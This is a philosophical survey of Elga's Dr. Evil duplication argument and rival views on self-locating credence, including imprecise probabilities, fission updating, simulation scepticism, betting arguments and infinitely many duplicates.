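This defence works only if Dr. Evil still knows where he is after reading the letter. The traveller who looked at the good clock knew the time, but he seems to have stopped knowing it when he heard about the bad one. Dr. Evil's defender can reply that Dr. Evil knew who he was long before the PDF made Dup, like a traveller who read the time when the station had only one clock. That traveller keeps his knowledge because he remembers when he looked, and nobody who looked later has that memory. But Dup seems to remember the same history as Dr. Evil, so remembering it doesn't set Dr. Evil apart.

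Suppose he keeps his knowledge anyway. The externalist can tell him that if he is Dr. Evil, he has conclusive evidence of it, but that doesn't help a man who is wondering whether he is Dr. Evil. Dr. Evil and Dup can both try to follow the advice "be certain if you know", and both will think they know. The externalist may answer that people often can't tell whether they are following good advice. For example, the advice to believe only honest witnesses is sound, even though a clever liar can trick anyone into breaking it. That seems right, so an outside observer could call Dr. Evil reasonable for defying the threat and Dup unreasonable for doing the same. But the man holding the letter still can't find out which verdict applies to him.

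John Campbell's view of experience would separate the two men even earlier. As Weatherson reports it, two people in duplicate prison cells looking at duplicate coffee cups have different experiences, because each is experiencing a different cup. By the same reasoning, Dr. Evil and Dup have different experiences because they are looking at different pieces of paper, so they are not in the same state. Elga's principle would then be true but never apply to anyone, and Weatherson doubts that Elga would be happy with this defence.

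Campbell's view doesn't help the villain much. Each man can truly think "I am the one looking at *this* letter", but neither learns from that thought whether he is on the moon. Elga could restate his principle to cover people who can't tell their situations apart, even if their experiences aren't strictly the same. He already comes close to this when he writes of experiences that "feel just the same".

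Weatherson says that the objection from externalism shows only that Elga's principle will appeal to fewer philosophers. Elga surely rejects both theories, he says, so it would beg the question to assume them against him. Weatherson's more modest point, that Al may not know whether externalism is true, is harder for Elga to dismiss. If externalism is true, Al's memories might give him a reason to raise his credence in heads when he wakes in COMA. Since Al can't tell whether his credence should move, or in which direction, Weatherson thinks it should be a spread of values that includes 10%. Elga needs Al to be sure that his memories give him no reason to change his credence, and someone could be unsure of that without being an externalist.

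### Carrying an old certainty forward

The past might also matter because Dr. Evil was certain who he was before the copying, and perhaps he should keep that belief until he learns something that counts against it. *Belief update across fission* (Schwarz 2015) proposes a rule for how beliefs should carry over when one person becomes two. In its example, Fred lives on a planet called Sunday with two moons called Monday and Tuesday. While he sleeps, a machine scans and destroys his body and sends a signal to both moons, where other machines rebuild him.

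The rule has two steps. First, Fred's credence in each predicament moves forward to the predicament that comes next. Then he adjusts his credences to his new evidence in the ordinary way. If a predicament v has two successors, they share its credence. Schwarz writes τᵥ(w) for the share that goes to the successor w, so after the first step

credence in w = the sum, over all earlier predicaments v, of P(v) × τᵥ(w).

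The shares from each v add up to 1. Schwarz thinks that Fred's successors should be undecided between the two moons until they get evidence about where they are, and he finds an even split plausible. So copying alone can turn an earlier certainty into doubt.

But Schwarz adds that if one successor is in a sceptical scenario, the split should arguably favour the other. He doesn't discuss Dr. Evil, but Dup is clearly in a sceptical scenario, a fake moon base in a "skepticism lab". A villain who wanted to stay 90% sure that he is Dr. Evil could give the successor on the moon a share of 0.9. He would then have to explain why he may favour the happier scenario when he knows that both are real. Schwarz gives no argument that he may, and Elga denies that there is one.

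Schwarz's rule conflicts with Elga's principle even if nobody favours any scenario. Suppose Fred knows that his universe contains two planets that have been exact duplicates until now, and that one is about to undergo fission, which will give its Fred two successors. He is 50% confident of being on each planet. Afterwards three people are in the same state, so Elga's principle gives each possibility 1/3. Fred's confidence that he started on the splitting planet rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and he could have predicted this rise whatever he was going to observe. Schwarz thinks that rationality shouldn't require such a change. His rule gives 1/4 to each successor on the splitting planet and 1/2 to the person on the other planet. Sebens and Carroll regard jumps like this as a common result of indifference and not as a refutation of it.

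The disagreement could matter to the PDF. Suppose it makes one duplicate of Dr. Evil, then nine more from that duplicate, and tells all eleven men so. On Elga's principle, the reader of the letter should have a credence of 1/11 in being Dr. Evil. On Schwarz's rule with even splits, he should have a credence of 1/2, because the ten duplicates share the half that went to the first. If Schwarz is right, the PDF has to copy the original repeatedly, rather than copy a duplicate, to lower that credence further.

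### Why "you might be a simulation" is not enough

Field's maintenance man has good reason to wonder whether he is a brain in a vat only after he has seen the brains. On his way to his first day at work, he could reasonably have dismissed the same thought. Elga's contrast between two kinds of sceptical hypothesis explains both this difference and what a threatener has to provide.

Suppose the PDF has copied nobody and only writes to Dr. Evil that, for all he knows, he is a simulation in its laboratory. It adds that if he is one, it will torture him unless he surrenders. To take this threat seriously, he would have to suspect that most of his beliefs about the world are false. On Elga's view, he may dismiss that suspicion without disproving it.

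The actual letter requires a much smaller change. Dr. Evil knows that the PDF is honest, so he adds Dup's existence to his beliefs and keeps the rest. Elga treats *propositions* as true or false of whole worlds, with no reference to "me" or "now". The hypothesis that he is Dup therefore contradicts no proposition Dr. Evil believes, and he can't dismiss it in the same way. A threatener therefore has to convince the victim that a duplicate does exist, not just that one might.

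The victim's reasoning may still have a problem. If he suspects that he is a copy in somebody's laboratory, he may wonder whether he can still trust his evidence that any copy exists. Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, raises a similar question against the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues from the physical limits of computation that an advanced civilization could run enormous numbers of simulations of its ancestors. He concludes that nearly all observers with experiences like ours live in simulations, unless almost no civilizations get that far or almost none of those that do are interested in running them. He adds that our confidence that we are simulated should equal the fraction of such observers who are. In the same way, he argues, someone who knows only that 60% of people carry a stretch of junk DNA with no noticeable effects should be 60%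 confident that he carries it.

Birch replies that Bostrom must assume, oddly, that a person has good evidence about the limits of computers but no good evidence that he has two real hands. If he is a simulation, the physics he has learned may be as unreal as his hands. His simulators could make hugely powerful computers seem possible just by giving one observer the right experiences. About the limits of computation, he could safely infer only that at least one civilization could run at least one simulation. As his suspicion that he is simulated grows, he therefore has less reason to rely on the physics that led to it.

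Birch accepts that Elga's cases escape this problem. If a human being and a brain in a vat share all their experiences, beliefs and evidence, and the human's beliefs about the world are well founded, then so are the brain's. Either of them can doubt which one he is without doubting anything about the world they share. Birch grants for the sake of argument that they share their evidence, and notes that Williamson would disagree. The match has to be exact, because if a man knew that the human and the brain saw bananas in different colours, and didn't know which he was, he could no longer trust his belief about the colour of bananas.

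The PDF's threat passes this test because Dup and Dr. Evil read the same true letter. Even if the reader is Dup, the PDF did make Dup. Dup's reasons for trusting the PDF are also sound, since he got them from Dr. Evil, who learned them in the real world.

A threat from someone who can make up memories from scratch might not pass this test. The victim would have to consider that the past he remembers may never have happened, including whatever taught him that the threatener was honest. The same goes for a threatener who claims only to have simulated many people roughly like the victim. Birch thinks that simulations of "human-type" experience would almost never match a particular person in every respect, so Elga's exception would not cover them. Because the victim might be one of these simulated people, he can doubt the threatener's claim.

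### One mind with several bodies

Tappenden (2017), in *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation*, explores the possibility that only one person is reading the letter, not two as everyone so far has assumed. On what he calls the unitary interpretation of mind, brains with exactly the same structure and activity all belong to a single mind, however far apart they are and even if nothing causally connects them.

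The idea that two exactly similar people might be one person goes back at least to Leibniz, who had a character in a dialogue ask why two such people in distant spheres should not be one and the same, then immediately call this a "manifest absurdity". A thought experiment in Zuboff's *One Self* (1990) makes a person seem less closely tied to a particular brain than most people suppose. Zuboff imagines someone exchanging a quarter of your brain with a quarter of another person's. Afterwards you are wholly there, in the same place, as if nothing had happened. A second exchange starts from the same position, so it changes just as little, and after four you would still be where you were, with none of your original brain. This doesn't prove that two matching brains share one mind, since someone could accept it and still count a separate person for each brain.

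Tappenden uses a closed box to explain how a single mind could become two. The box is in front of an observer whose mind spans many parallel universes, and it contains a duck in some of them and a rabbit in others. While the box is shut, all her brains are alike and she is one person. When she opens it, her brains receive different stimuli, and she becomes two people, one who sees a duck and one who sees a rabbit.

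Tappenden applies this to a version of Elga's story with two duplicates of Dr. Evil on Earth. On this view, Dr. Evil is one person with three bodies, so it no longer makes sense for him to ask which one he is, but he can ask what he will see when he opens the door of the battlestation. One of his bodies will face the moon and two will face the Earth, so Tappenden says that Dr. Evil's credence in seeing the Earth should be 2/3, the same figure that Elga's principle gives for being one of the duplicates.

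On this view, Dr. Evil's memory of growing up as an evil mastermind is accurate, and he can be certain that he is Dr. Evil. But he still isn't safe if he refuses to surrender, because he will split when the PDF begins the torture. Tappenden adopts an account of identity over time on which a person who splits will be each of the resulting people. Dr. Evil will therefore be the man on the moon and also the man under torture, though never both at once. He can't dismiss the tortured man as a mere duplicate, because that man lived the life he remembers.

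The figure of 2/3 is open to question. Opening the door produces two people, one who sees the moon and one who sees the Earth, so one might expect each outcome to get 1/2. Tappenden argues for 2/3 by analogy with a case in which Dr. Evil's mind spans many universes, and in each a chance process puts the Earth outside the door with probability 2/3. About two thirds of his bodies would then face the Earth, and he should be 2/3 confident of seeing it. Tappenden concludes that Dr. Evil should also treat the proportion of bodies as if it were a probability when the PDF has placed them deliberately. But the chance process justifies the credence in the analogy, and the PDF used no such process. Someone who believes that identical bodies add no extra minds could reasonably ask why they should add probability. If they don't, the brain race is pointless, because a million identical brains suffering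 the same torture would still be one person.

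## Whether uncertainty about who one is has a numerical probability

Elga says that a man who reads the PDF's letter should be 50% confident that he is Dr. Evil, while Azhar and colleagues would let him be 90% confident. Weatherson thinks that Dr. Evil's evidence about who he is does not support any exact degree of belief, not even 50%.

### Roulette and distant wars

Weatherson relies on a distinction between risk and uncertainty from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player facing a fair wheel doesn't know where the ball will land, but she has good reason to give each of the 37 pockets the same probability. Weatherson calls propositions like "the ball will land in pocket 18" *risky*. Nobody has a comparable reason to assign a particular probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century, and Weatherson calls such propositions *uncertain*. Keynes's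 examples, from 1937, include the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time, about which he wrote, "We simply do not know." The difference is one of degree, and Keynes thought the weather only moderately uncertain.

A person can be justified in assigning a numerical probability to a proposition even when its truth is already settled. Suppose the roulette player looks away just as the ball drops. The chance that it is in pocket 18 is now either 1 or 0, and she doesn't know which, but she should still be 1/37 confident that it is there. The fact that the reader of the letter already is one man or the other is therefore no objection to Elga. Weatherson objects instead that the reader has nothing like the roulette wheel to justify a particular number.

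Older principles of indifference required equal probability for any possibilities people had no evidence to choose between. Weatherson thinks this uses ignorance as a guide to action, which breaks the rule "garbage in, garbage out". He holds that people start out uncertain and need evidence before they may treat a question as risky. He grants that Elga's principle is far more careful than its predecessors, but thinks it has the same flaw.

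Elga's defenders can say that Dr. Evil is not ignorant in the way Keynes was about copper. Dr. Evil may know everything about both bases and both men, including that the two men match perfectly. That match looks like a reason for even odds, much as the equal size of a roulette wheel's pockets is. But the equal pockets matter because the spinning wheel sends the ball into one of them, and nothing sent the reader of the letter into one base rather than the other.

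### Treating two people alike without saying one half

If Dr. Evil has no exact credence, a single probability function can't represent his beliefs, so Weatherson uses a set of functions, S. The functions are like members of a committee who each have exact credences but disagree with one another. For any proposition p, the range S(p) contains every probability the members give to p. If p is risky, all the members agree and the range is a single number. If p is very uncertain, the range may stretch from 0 to 1. A person whose range contains more than one number has an *imprecise credence* in p.

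Such a person considers p more probable than q only if every function in the set assigns p a higher probability, and equally probable only if every function assigns them the same probability. So if his credence in being Dup runs from 0.2 to 0.8, he doesn't consider being Dup more likely than heads on a fair coin, or less likely, or exactly as likely. When he learns something, he conditionalizes each function on it separately.

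If a set of probability functions represents Dr. Evil's uncertainty, he can treat the two possibilities alike without giving each one half. He can have a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for being Dr. Evil and the same range for being Dup. The set includes a function that gives 0.3 to being Dr. Evil and 0.7 to being Dup, but it also includes one that reverses these figures, so the set as a whole favours neither possibility. Dr. Evil still violates Elga's principle, because most of his functions give the two possibilities unequal probabilities. Weatherson concludes that symmetry supports only giving the two possibilities equal ranges, not giving each a probability of one half.

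With more than two candidates, equal ranges are not enough. Suppose the PDF has made two duplicates, and Dr. Evil's set includes these three functions and any mixture of them:

| | Dr. Evil | First duplicate | Second duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Function 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Function 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Each man's probability ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 across the functions in the set, but the only function that gives Dr. Evil 0.5 gives the first duplicate a higher probability than the second. After a referee raised this problem, Weatherson added a stricter condition, requiring that if the set contains a function, it also contains every function produced by reassigning that function's probabilities among the men.

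A villain who stays 90% sure that he is Dr. Evil doesn't meet this condition, because his credence is a single number that favours one man. With one duplicate, any symmetrical range is centred on one half. Weatherson's villain therefore includes Elga's figure in his range but refuses to single it out.

It is less clear how wide O'Leary's range should be. Weatherson thinks his credence that it is one o'clock should be a range such as 0.4 to 0.6, 0.2 to 0.8 or 0 to 1. But if the evidence can't single out 0.5, it may not be able to single out 0.2 as the lower end of a range either. Weatherson could reply that the range has no exact ends and that the figures only approximate it.

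### What the waking man learns about the coin

Elga's argument for one half depends on his claim that whoever wakes in COMA has learned nothing relevant to the toss and so should stay 10% confident in heads. Weatherson replies that Al has no evidence that his new evidence is relevant, which is different from having evidence that it is irrelevant. He gives four reasons for this view.

He first points out that Al always learns something on waking. Al sees certain colours, feels certain aches, and perhaps thinks about the money supply or his kidneys. Al couldn't predict these details the night before, and he doesn't know that they are unrelated to whether he is Al or the duplicate. Since his identity correlates with the coin toss, he can't be sure they are unrelated to the toss either.

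Darren Bradley, a philosopher who defends Elga against Weatherson, answers that the researchers can copy Al molecule for molecule and put the duplicate in an exactly similar room. If Al would wake thinking about his kidneys, so would the duplicate, and neither could use the thought to work out which one he is. This seems right, because even if chance events in the brain affect what a person thinks of on waking, each thought is equally likely for two exact copies.

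Weatherson also relies on his point that Al may not know whether externalism about evidence is true. Bradley replies that a person deciding what to believe can use only his internal state, though he admits that this will not convince any externalist.

The most original of the four considerations involves a horse race. Six horses are running in the Gold Cup. Mack rolls a fair die and bets on the horse whose number comes up. Jane knows his method, but she hasn't seen the roll and knows nothing about horses. For her, "the die landed on 2" is risky, with a probability of 1/6, and "Horse 2 won" is uncertain. Then she hears a party starting next door and realises that Mack has won. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if Horse 2 won, so she must have the same attitude to both. Weatherson thinks the roll becomes uncertain for her.

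His theory of imprecise credence yields this result. Suppose one of Jane's functions gives Horse 2 a probability of 0.3. After the news, it also gives 0.3 to the die having landed on 2, because a fair die is equally likely to land on any horse's number. Her range for Horse 2 therefore becomes her range for a roll of 2.

Al resembles Jane, with the coin in place of the die and his identity in place of the race. Before he sleeps, heads is risky. When he wakes in COMA, he learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Suppose that in TOSS&DUPLICATION, where both men wake, his credence in being Al would run from 20% to 80%, and that each of his functions treats the coin and his identity as independent. Conditionalizing each function on what he learns in COMA gives these results:

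| Credence in being Al when both wake | Credence in heads when only one wakes |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 3% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | about 31% |

Al's credence in heads therefore widens from 10% to a range of about 3% to 31%. Elga's figure lies inside that range, but Al no longer has a reason to prefer it to the others.

Bradley thinks the influence should run the other way, so that Jane becomes 1/6 confident in each horse. He argues that uncertainty comes from lacking information, and that it would be odd if learning more made her less sure of the roll of a fair die. In his supporting example, two horses race and Mack picks one by tossing a coin with a 99% chance of selecting Horse 1. When Jane hears that Mack has won, she surely has excellent evidence that Horse 1 won, and shouldn't stay as uncertain about the race as before.

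Weatherson's theory can accommodate most of this. If Jane's credence in Horse 1 ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 before the news, it ranges from about 0.96 to 0.997 afterwards, which is imprecise but very confident. The example counts against the widest range, though. If her credence ranged from 0 to 1, it still does after the news, because the functions at the two ends still assign 0 and 1. Someone who wants O'Leary's or Dr. Evil's credence to range from 0 to 1 would have to accept that evidence of this kind could never narrow it.

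Bradley also worries that uncertainty could never go away. Someone who doesn't know how many cards are in a deck has no exact credence that he will draw the ace of spades. When he learns that the deck has 52 cards, his credence should be 1/52, but Bradley fears that on Weatherson's view his earlier uncertainty would keep it inexact. That doesn't follow, because every probability function in the set that represents his credences can already assign drawing the ace a probability of 1/52 conditional on the deck having 52 cards. Once he learns the number, every function gives the draw a probability of 1/52, so his credence is exact.

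Another problem is harder to avoid. Jane's credence about the roll would also become imprecise if she heard that Mack had lost. A function that gave Horse 2 a probability of 0.3 would then give a probability of 0.14 that the die landed on 2, and one that gave Horse 2 0.1 would give 0.18. It is strange for Jane to hold an exact credence of 1/6 before the race ends when she can predict that she will lose it whether she hears that Mack won or lost, even though nobody will have touched the die.

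The horse race also can't show that Al's identity was uncertain to begin with. Jane is uncertain because horses differ in speed and form and she doesn't know how. Al knows of no such difference between himself and the duplicate. Bradley considers the suggestion that uncertainty spreads only where a person has evidence he can't weigh, such as one horse's good form against another's liking for soft ground, but replies that Al isn't in that position. If Al should be exactly 50% confident that he is Al, he comes out of COMA exactly 10% confident in heads, and no uncertainty spreads.

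Weatherson's fourth consideration is still a good answer to Elga's argument from COMA. Elga observes that waking gives Al no reason to become more or less confident in heads. Weatherson agrees, but denies that this gives Al a reason to keep the same credence. Al's credence can widen from 10% to a range around 10% without Al becoming more or less confident in heads.

Bradley rejects even widening, because he thinks that purely self-locating news should not change a person's beliefs about the world. Bradley (2011), in *Self-location is no problem for conditionalization*, defends the related claim that, in an important range of cases, gaining a belief about what time it is should not affect beliefs whose truth doesn't change with time. How the coin landed is a fact about the world. Bradley argues that the only overnight changes are that Al loses track of who he is and knows that time has passed.

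### Two bets on being the original

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), Elga later rejected imprecise credences in general, arguing that a perfectly rational person always has exact credences, on the grounds that nobody has a good account of how a person with ranges should act. The paper begins with a case that seems to favour ranges. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. For one's confidence that the next object will be toothpaste, a range such as 10% to 80% seems more reasonable than any exact figure.

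His argument uses two bets on some proposition H, which he offers one right after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Anyone who takes both bets is sure to gain $5. The bettor cares only about money, knows in advance that both offers are coming, and won't change his mind about H between them. Elga claims that the bettor would be irrational to refuse both.

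Let H be "I am the original", and suppose the PDF offers the bets to the reader of the letter and pays whoever wins. If the reader has an exact credence p in being Dr. Evil, the expected value is 15 − 25p dollars for bet A and 25p − 10 dollars for bet B. Bet A is worth taking if p is below 0.6, and bet B if p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions, so a reader with an exact credence never refuses both bets.

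The advice is less clear for a reader whose credence runs from 0.2 to 0.8. Bet A has an expected gain of $10 under some of his probability functions and an expected loss of $5 under others, and the same is true of bet B. If he may therefore accept or reject each bet, as seems natural, he may reject both and give up the $5 that accepting both would guarantee.

Elga considers several rules that would prevent this. The bettor could bet by the midpoint of his range, which is one half if the range is symmetrical. That would save the $5, but it would also give him the same betting odds as Elga's indifference principle, so the range would serve no purpose. Alternatively, after refusing bet A, he could drop every probability function on which it was a good bet. He would then become more confident that he was Dr. Evil merely because he had refused a bet. Elga objects that a rational person never has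 to change his opinion when his evidence stays the same.

He could also plan to accept bet B if he refuses bet A. Elga replies that bet B offers the same money at the same risk whether or not another bet came before it. If someone cares only about money, refusing bet B can't be irrational in one case and rational in the other. Elga gives the same reply to the suggestion that each refusal is rational but the sequence of two refusals is not.

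The best answer comes from a cautious rule that Elga at first thought he had refuted. Under this rule, a person chooses the option whose worst expected value, across the probability functions in his set, is highest. If the reader applied it to each bet separately, he would refuse both, since each could have an expected value of −$5. But he knows both offers are coming, so he can plan ahead. If he refuses bet A, he will refuse bet B too and end up with nothing. If he accepts bet A, he will also want bet B, because the pair guarantees $5 and bet A alone doesn't. Since $5 is better than nothing, he accepts both.

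Sahlin and Weirich defend this rule against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that his argument does not refute it, but adds that the rule has other drawbacks. For example, it sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid receiving relevant information.

Others resist the argument without relying on the cautious rule. Seamus Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes overly strong principles of rationality and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that treating imprecise credence as a case of vagueness avoids the argument. This idea fits the two bets well, because every function in the reader's set recommends at least one of them. It could therefore be definite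 that he should take at least one bet but indefinite which.

Even if Elga's argument had succeeded, it would not have shown by itself that the reader should be 50% confident of being Dr. Evil. A credence of 0.9 is as exact as one of 0.5, and Elga says his claim allows more than one exact credence to be rational on the same evidence. But combined with Weatherson's demand that the two men get the same treatment, the argument would lead to one half without COMA, since one half is the only exact credence that favours neither man. The cautious rule blocks this shorter argument, but some philosophers will think the rule's drawbacks are too serious.

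### Adlam's two kinds of self-locating doubt

Weatherson allows a range but insists that it be symmetrical. Adlam goes further, arguing that reason does not constrain Dr. Evil's credences about who he is, except perhaps by requiring them to obey the laws of probability. On this view, a reader of the letter may be certain that he is Dr. Evil, or certain that he is Dup, without being irrational.

She distinguishes pure from superficial self-locating uncertainty. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has only *superficial* uncertainty. He wakes at only one time that morning, and if he had woken at a different time, the world would be different. Processes in his body determine when he wakes, and a doctor who knew about them could estimate the time. Uncertainty is *pure* when all the predicaments a person might be in belong to the same possible world. O'Leary's uncertainty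 about whether it is one o'clock or two is pure, because his world contains both awakenings, and so is Dr. Evil's uncertainty about who he is.

Another of Adlam's examples shows how easily a pure case can turn into a superficial one. Someone makes two copies of a woman, destroys the original, and dyes one copy's hair blue and the other's green. Before they look, each copy wonders which of the two she is. Now suppose that one dye makes the eyes sting and the copies don't know which. The copy with sore eyes can ask whether the stinging dye is the blue one, which is a question about the world that a bystander could ask too. In the Dr. Evil case, Dr. Evil and Dup can each wonder "Which one am I?", but a bystander who knew all the facts about them would have nothing left to ask, since it is trivial that Dr. Evil is Dr. Evil.

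Adlam thinks intuitions about equal credence come from superficial cases, which are almost the only kind people meet in everyday life. In those cases, some physical process determines the answer and gives people a reason for their credences. No such process placed the reader of the letter in Dr. Evil's body or in Dup's.

She uses Bertrand's paradox to argue that indifference requires such a process. The paradox is that spreading credence evenly over the possibilities gives different answers depending on how one divides them up. Suppose someone drops a needle on a floor of parallel boards, each as wide as the needle is long. Spreading credence evenly over the needle's possible angles gives a probability of about 64% that it crosses a crack. Spreading it evenly over the distances the needle might span across the boards gives 50%. Which answer is right depends on how the person drops the needle,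 and one can check by experiment. Assuming even angles works well if the person drops it blindly, but not if they aim at the cracks.

According to Adlam, duplicates raise the same choice between ways of counting possibilities. Elga counts one for each conscious observer, but one could also count by body mass. If Dup weighed twice as much as Dr. Evil and neither could feel the difference, counting by mass would make each of them 2/3 confident of being Dup. The way the needle is dropped shows which way of counting is right, but no similar process determined whether one is Dr. Evil or Dup.

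Most people will say that counting by mass is silly. David Builes, who defends a principle like Elga's, points out that the principle already specifies what to count, since it is stated in terms of centered worlds. Adlam answers that one could also stipulate that every face of a die is equally likely, and that principle would be wrong whenever the die was weighted. Builes also argues that none of the usual reasons for preferring one hypothesis, such as simplicity, could favour one centered world over another in the same world. Adlam agrees but thinks this undermines the principle, because with an ordinary die there are reasons that happen to balance, whereas she says no reason could ever bear on which duplicate one is.

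Another of Builes's arguments applies directly to the defiant villain. If Dr. Evil is more confident of being Dr. Evil, he knows that Dup has the same evidence and is equally confident of being Dr. Evil, so he has to disagree with someone who reasons exactly as he does. Adlam replies that this is a problem only if the evidence supports a single answer. If people may choose their credences freely, two people can choose differently without either making a mistake. But Dr. Evil and Dup follow the same rule, knowing that it misleads one of them. Adlam can show that the rule is permissible only by relying on her claim that there are no reasons on either side.

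For larger groups, that claim has consequences that are hard to accept. Suppose a person knows that one of the thousand observers with his experiences is a simulation. If he could be certain that he wasn't simulated when none of them were, it seems that he should be nearly certain now. Adlam replies that the person's earlier certainty was about the world: he believed that experiences like his never occur in simulations. He has to abandon that belief completely as soon as there is one simulation, so his new credence needn't be close to his old one. This explains why he loses his old certainty, but it is just as hard to believe that someone could reasonably be 99% sure of being the one simulation among a thousand.

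### The step from COMA back to two waking men

Adlam's distinction between pure and superficial uncertainty also bears on Elga's coin-toss argument. In TOSS&DUPLICATION, Al's uncertainty is partly pure, because each result of the toss leaves both Al and a duplicate awake in the same world. In COMA, only one man wakes after each result, so the two possibilities left to him belong to different worlds and his uncertainty is superficial. Adlam allows that rationality may fix his credence in heads in COMA, as it usually does when uncertainty is superficial, but denies that it fixes the corresponding conditional credence in TOSS&DUPLICATION, P(heads | HA or TD).

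That figure depends on Al's credence that he is Al. If he may choose that credence freely, the figure has no single correct value and can't always equal the credence he should have in COMA. Adlam concludes that the usual reading of a conditional credence, as the credence one should adopt on learning the condition, fails when learning it turns pure uncertainty into superficial uncertainty.

Adlam's argument assumes that Al is free to choose his credence in being Al. Elga denies this, and could argue in reverse that because the figures match and COMA fixes one of them, Al is not free to choose.

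DELAYED COMA raises a difficulty for Adlam's view. A man who wakes 90% sure that he is Al should be 82% sure that he is about to go into a coma. If he is still awake after five minutes, ordinary conditionalization makes him 50% confident in heads. Adlam favours a kind of rule on which a person first divides his credence among possible worlds, and then among the people he might be in each. On such a rule he stays 10% confident in heads, because a man in his state would still be awake whichever way the coin landed. He therefore learns nothing about the coin from escaping a coma he thought very likely, even though the coin decided whether he would escape it. Adlam can say that the man's 82% was only a free choice, but then it is unclear what the man was worried about during those five minutes.

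### Bets that express what a person cares about

One could try to settle the right credence by asking which one does best in betting. Nick Bostrom defends a credence of 90% in an example about prisoners in a dungeon by pointing out that if all the prisoners bet accordingly, 90% of them will win. Adlam replies that this argument assumes the goal is for the group as a whole to win as much as possible, and that nobody has to share that goal.

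She imagines that someone makes five copies of her, keeps them asleep for a year, and destroys the original. The copies receive the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random and get food in proportion, so they wake with very different body masses, but none can tell yet which copy she is. Each must bet on her own number, and since they think alike, they all make the same bet. If they want as many copies as possible to win, they should bet on 1, which wins for two of them. If they care about each copy in proportion to her mass, they should bet on 10, because the heaviest copy outweighs the two lightest together.

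In general, if the bettors give copy i's winnings a weight cᵢ, the credences that serve their goal best are

pᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

The credences simply restate the weights, because once the copies have chosen their goal, they have nothing further to find out. Someone betting on a horse race, by contrast, still has to find out about the horses after deciding to win as much money as she can. Adlam concludes that such credences work in practice as a "caring measure", a term she takes from Hilary Greaves's work on quantum mechanics, and that reason doesn't dictate how much a person cares about each copy. She says the same about aiming at true beliefs, since one must first decide which observers should have them.

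This account fits someone arranging bets for a group of copies, but it fits Dr. Evil less well because he is selfish and gives no weight to duplicates. Dup feels the same way. The reader of the letter wants to escape torture himself, whichever man he is. Being 50% confident that he is Dup differs from caring equally about both men, just as fearing for oneself differs from fearing for a hostage.

Adlam can answer that no number serves this wish better than another. The reader is one man or the other, and he can't repeat the experiment to see how often he turns out to be Dup, because nothing makes a later reader the same "I" as an earlier one. A roulette player who bets only once in her life can't repeat her bet either, yet she should still be 1/37 confident that the ball will land in pocket 18. The wheel justifies her figure, but the reader's only basis for a figure is that he and another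 man match in every way he can detect.

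## Cases with very many or infinitely many duplicates

Weatherson also objects to the indifference principle because, as duplicates multiply, a person who follows it can end up with credences that break ordinary rules of probability. He tests the principle on several invented characters, and in most of his stories Dr. Evil makes the duplicates.

### A new element and a green room

Leslie, the scientist locked in the trunk of her car, satisfies Elga's wording of the principle whatever she thinks about the time, because she gives every exact half-life of her new element a credence of zero. Without a repair, Dr. Evil could escape the brain race just as easily. Weatherson points out that once someone told him about a new element but not its half-life, he could be certain that he was the original without violating the principle. Leslie could also be 90% confident that this was her first awakening,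 but, oddly, she would have to drop to 50% if she decided that the half-life was 1.415 nanoseconds.

One repair is to require Leslie to divide her confidence evenly between two similar predicaments, on the supposition that she is in one of them. For each possible half-life, she must then be 50% confident that this is her first awakening, supposing that half-life is correct. Weatherson notes that the laws of probability alone don't guarantee that she should be 50% confident overall when there are infinitely many possible half-lives, although this seems to follow. He therefore applies the principle to broader descriptions instead. Inferring what holds overall from what holds on every supposition also causes trouble in his later cases.

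In Dakota's case, Dr. Evil tells a woman in a bright green room that a student named Dakota now has 999 duplicates. Each of the thousand women sits in a numbered cell, and nobody knows which number the original has. The colours shift from green at cell 0 through blue at 250, red at 500 and yellow at 750, then back to green, so gradually that nobody can tell any cell from the next.

Elga's principle implies that Dakota should think she is as likely to be in cell 0 as in cell 1, as likely to be in cell 1 as in cell 2, and so on around the circle. She must then assign a credence of 1/1000 to being in each of the thousand cells. Even while looking at a green wall, she would have to think she was as likely to be in the red cell as in cell 0. This happens because equal credences between neighboring cells make the credences for all the cells equal, even though cells farther apart can look different.

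Weatherson thinks Elga has two good ways to avoid the problem. Elga could adopt Delia Graff Fara's view that different colours are never truly indistinguishable, so neighbouring cells aren't similar. Or he could borrow a method from Nelson Goodman and count two predicaments as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same predicaments. Suppose people can distinguish two cells only if they are at least ten cells apart. Cell 10 then looks different from cell 0 but not from cell 1, so cells 0 and 1 don't count as similar.

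With either repair, the principle still does not cover neighbouring cells. If the PDF had painted Dup's replica base one shade too light, Dr. Evil could stay certain of who he was without violating the principle, even though he couldn't see the difference. Anyone persuaded by Elga's reasons would want Dr. Evil's credence that he is Dup to stay close to one half, so the principle would need a further rule for near matches. The PDF's letter avoids the problem because it describes an exact match.

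### Infinitely many Morgans

Dr. Evil tells Morgan that he has been duplicating her faster and faster, and that there are now infinitely many of her. He has written a serial number in invisible ink on each woman's left leg, with 0 for the original, 1 for the first duplicate, and so on. How confident should Morgan be that her number is 0?

Elga's principle requires Morgan to give every number the same credence. That credence can't be one in a million, because a million and one numbers would then have a total credence above 1. Any other positive credence would also push the total above 1 if there were enough numbers, so the credence must be zero. Morgan should therefore be certain that her number isn't 0. She should also be certain that it is higher than a million, or any other number anyone names, because the credences for all the numbers up to that point add up to zero.

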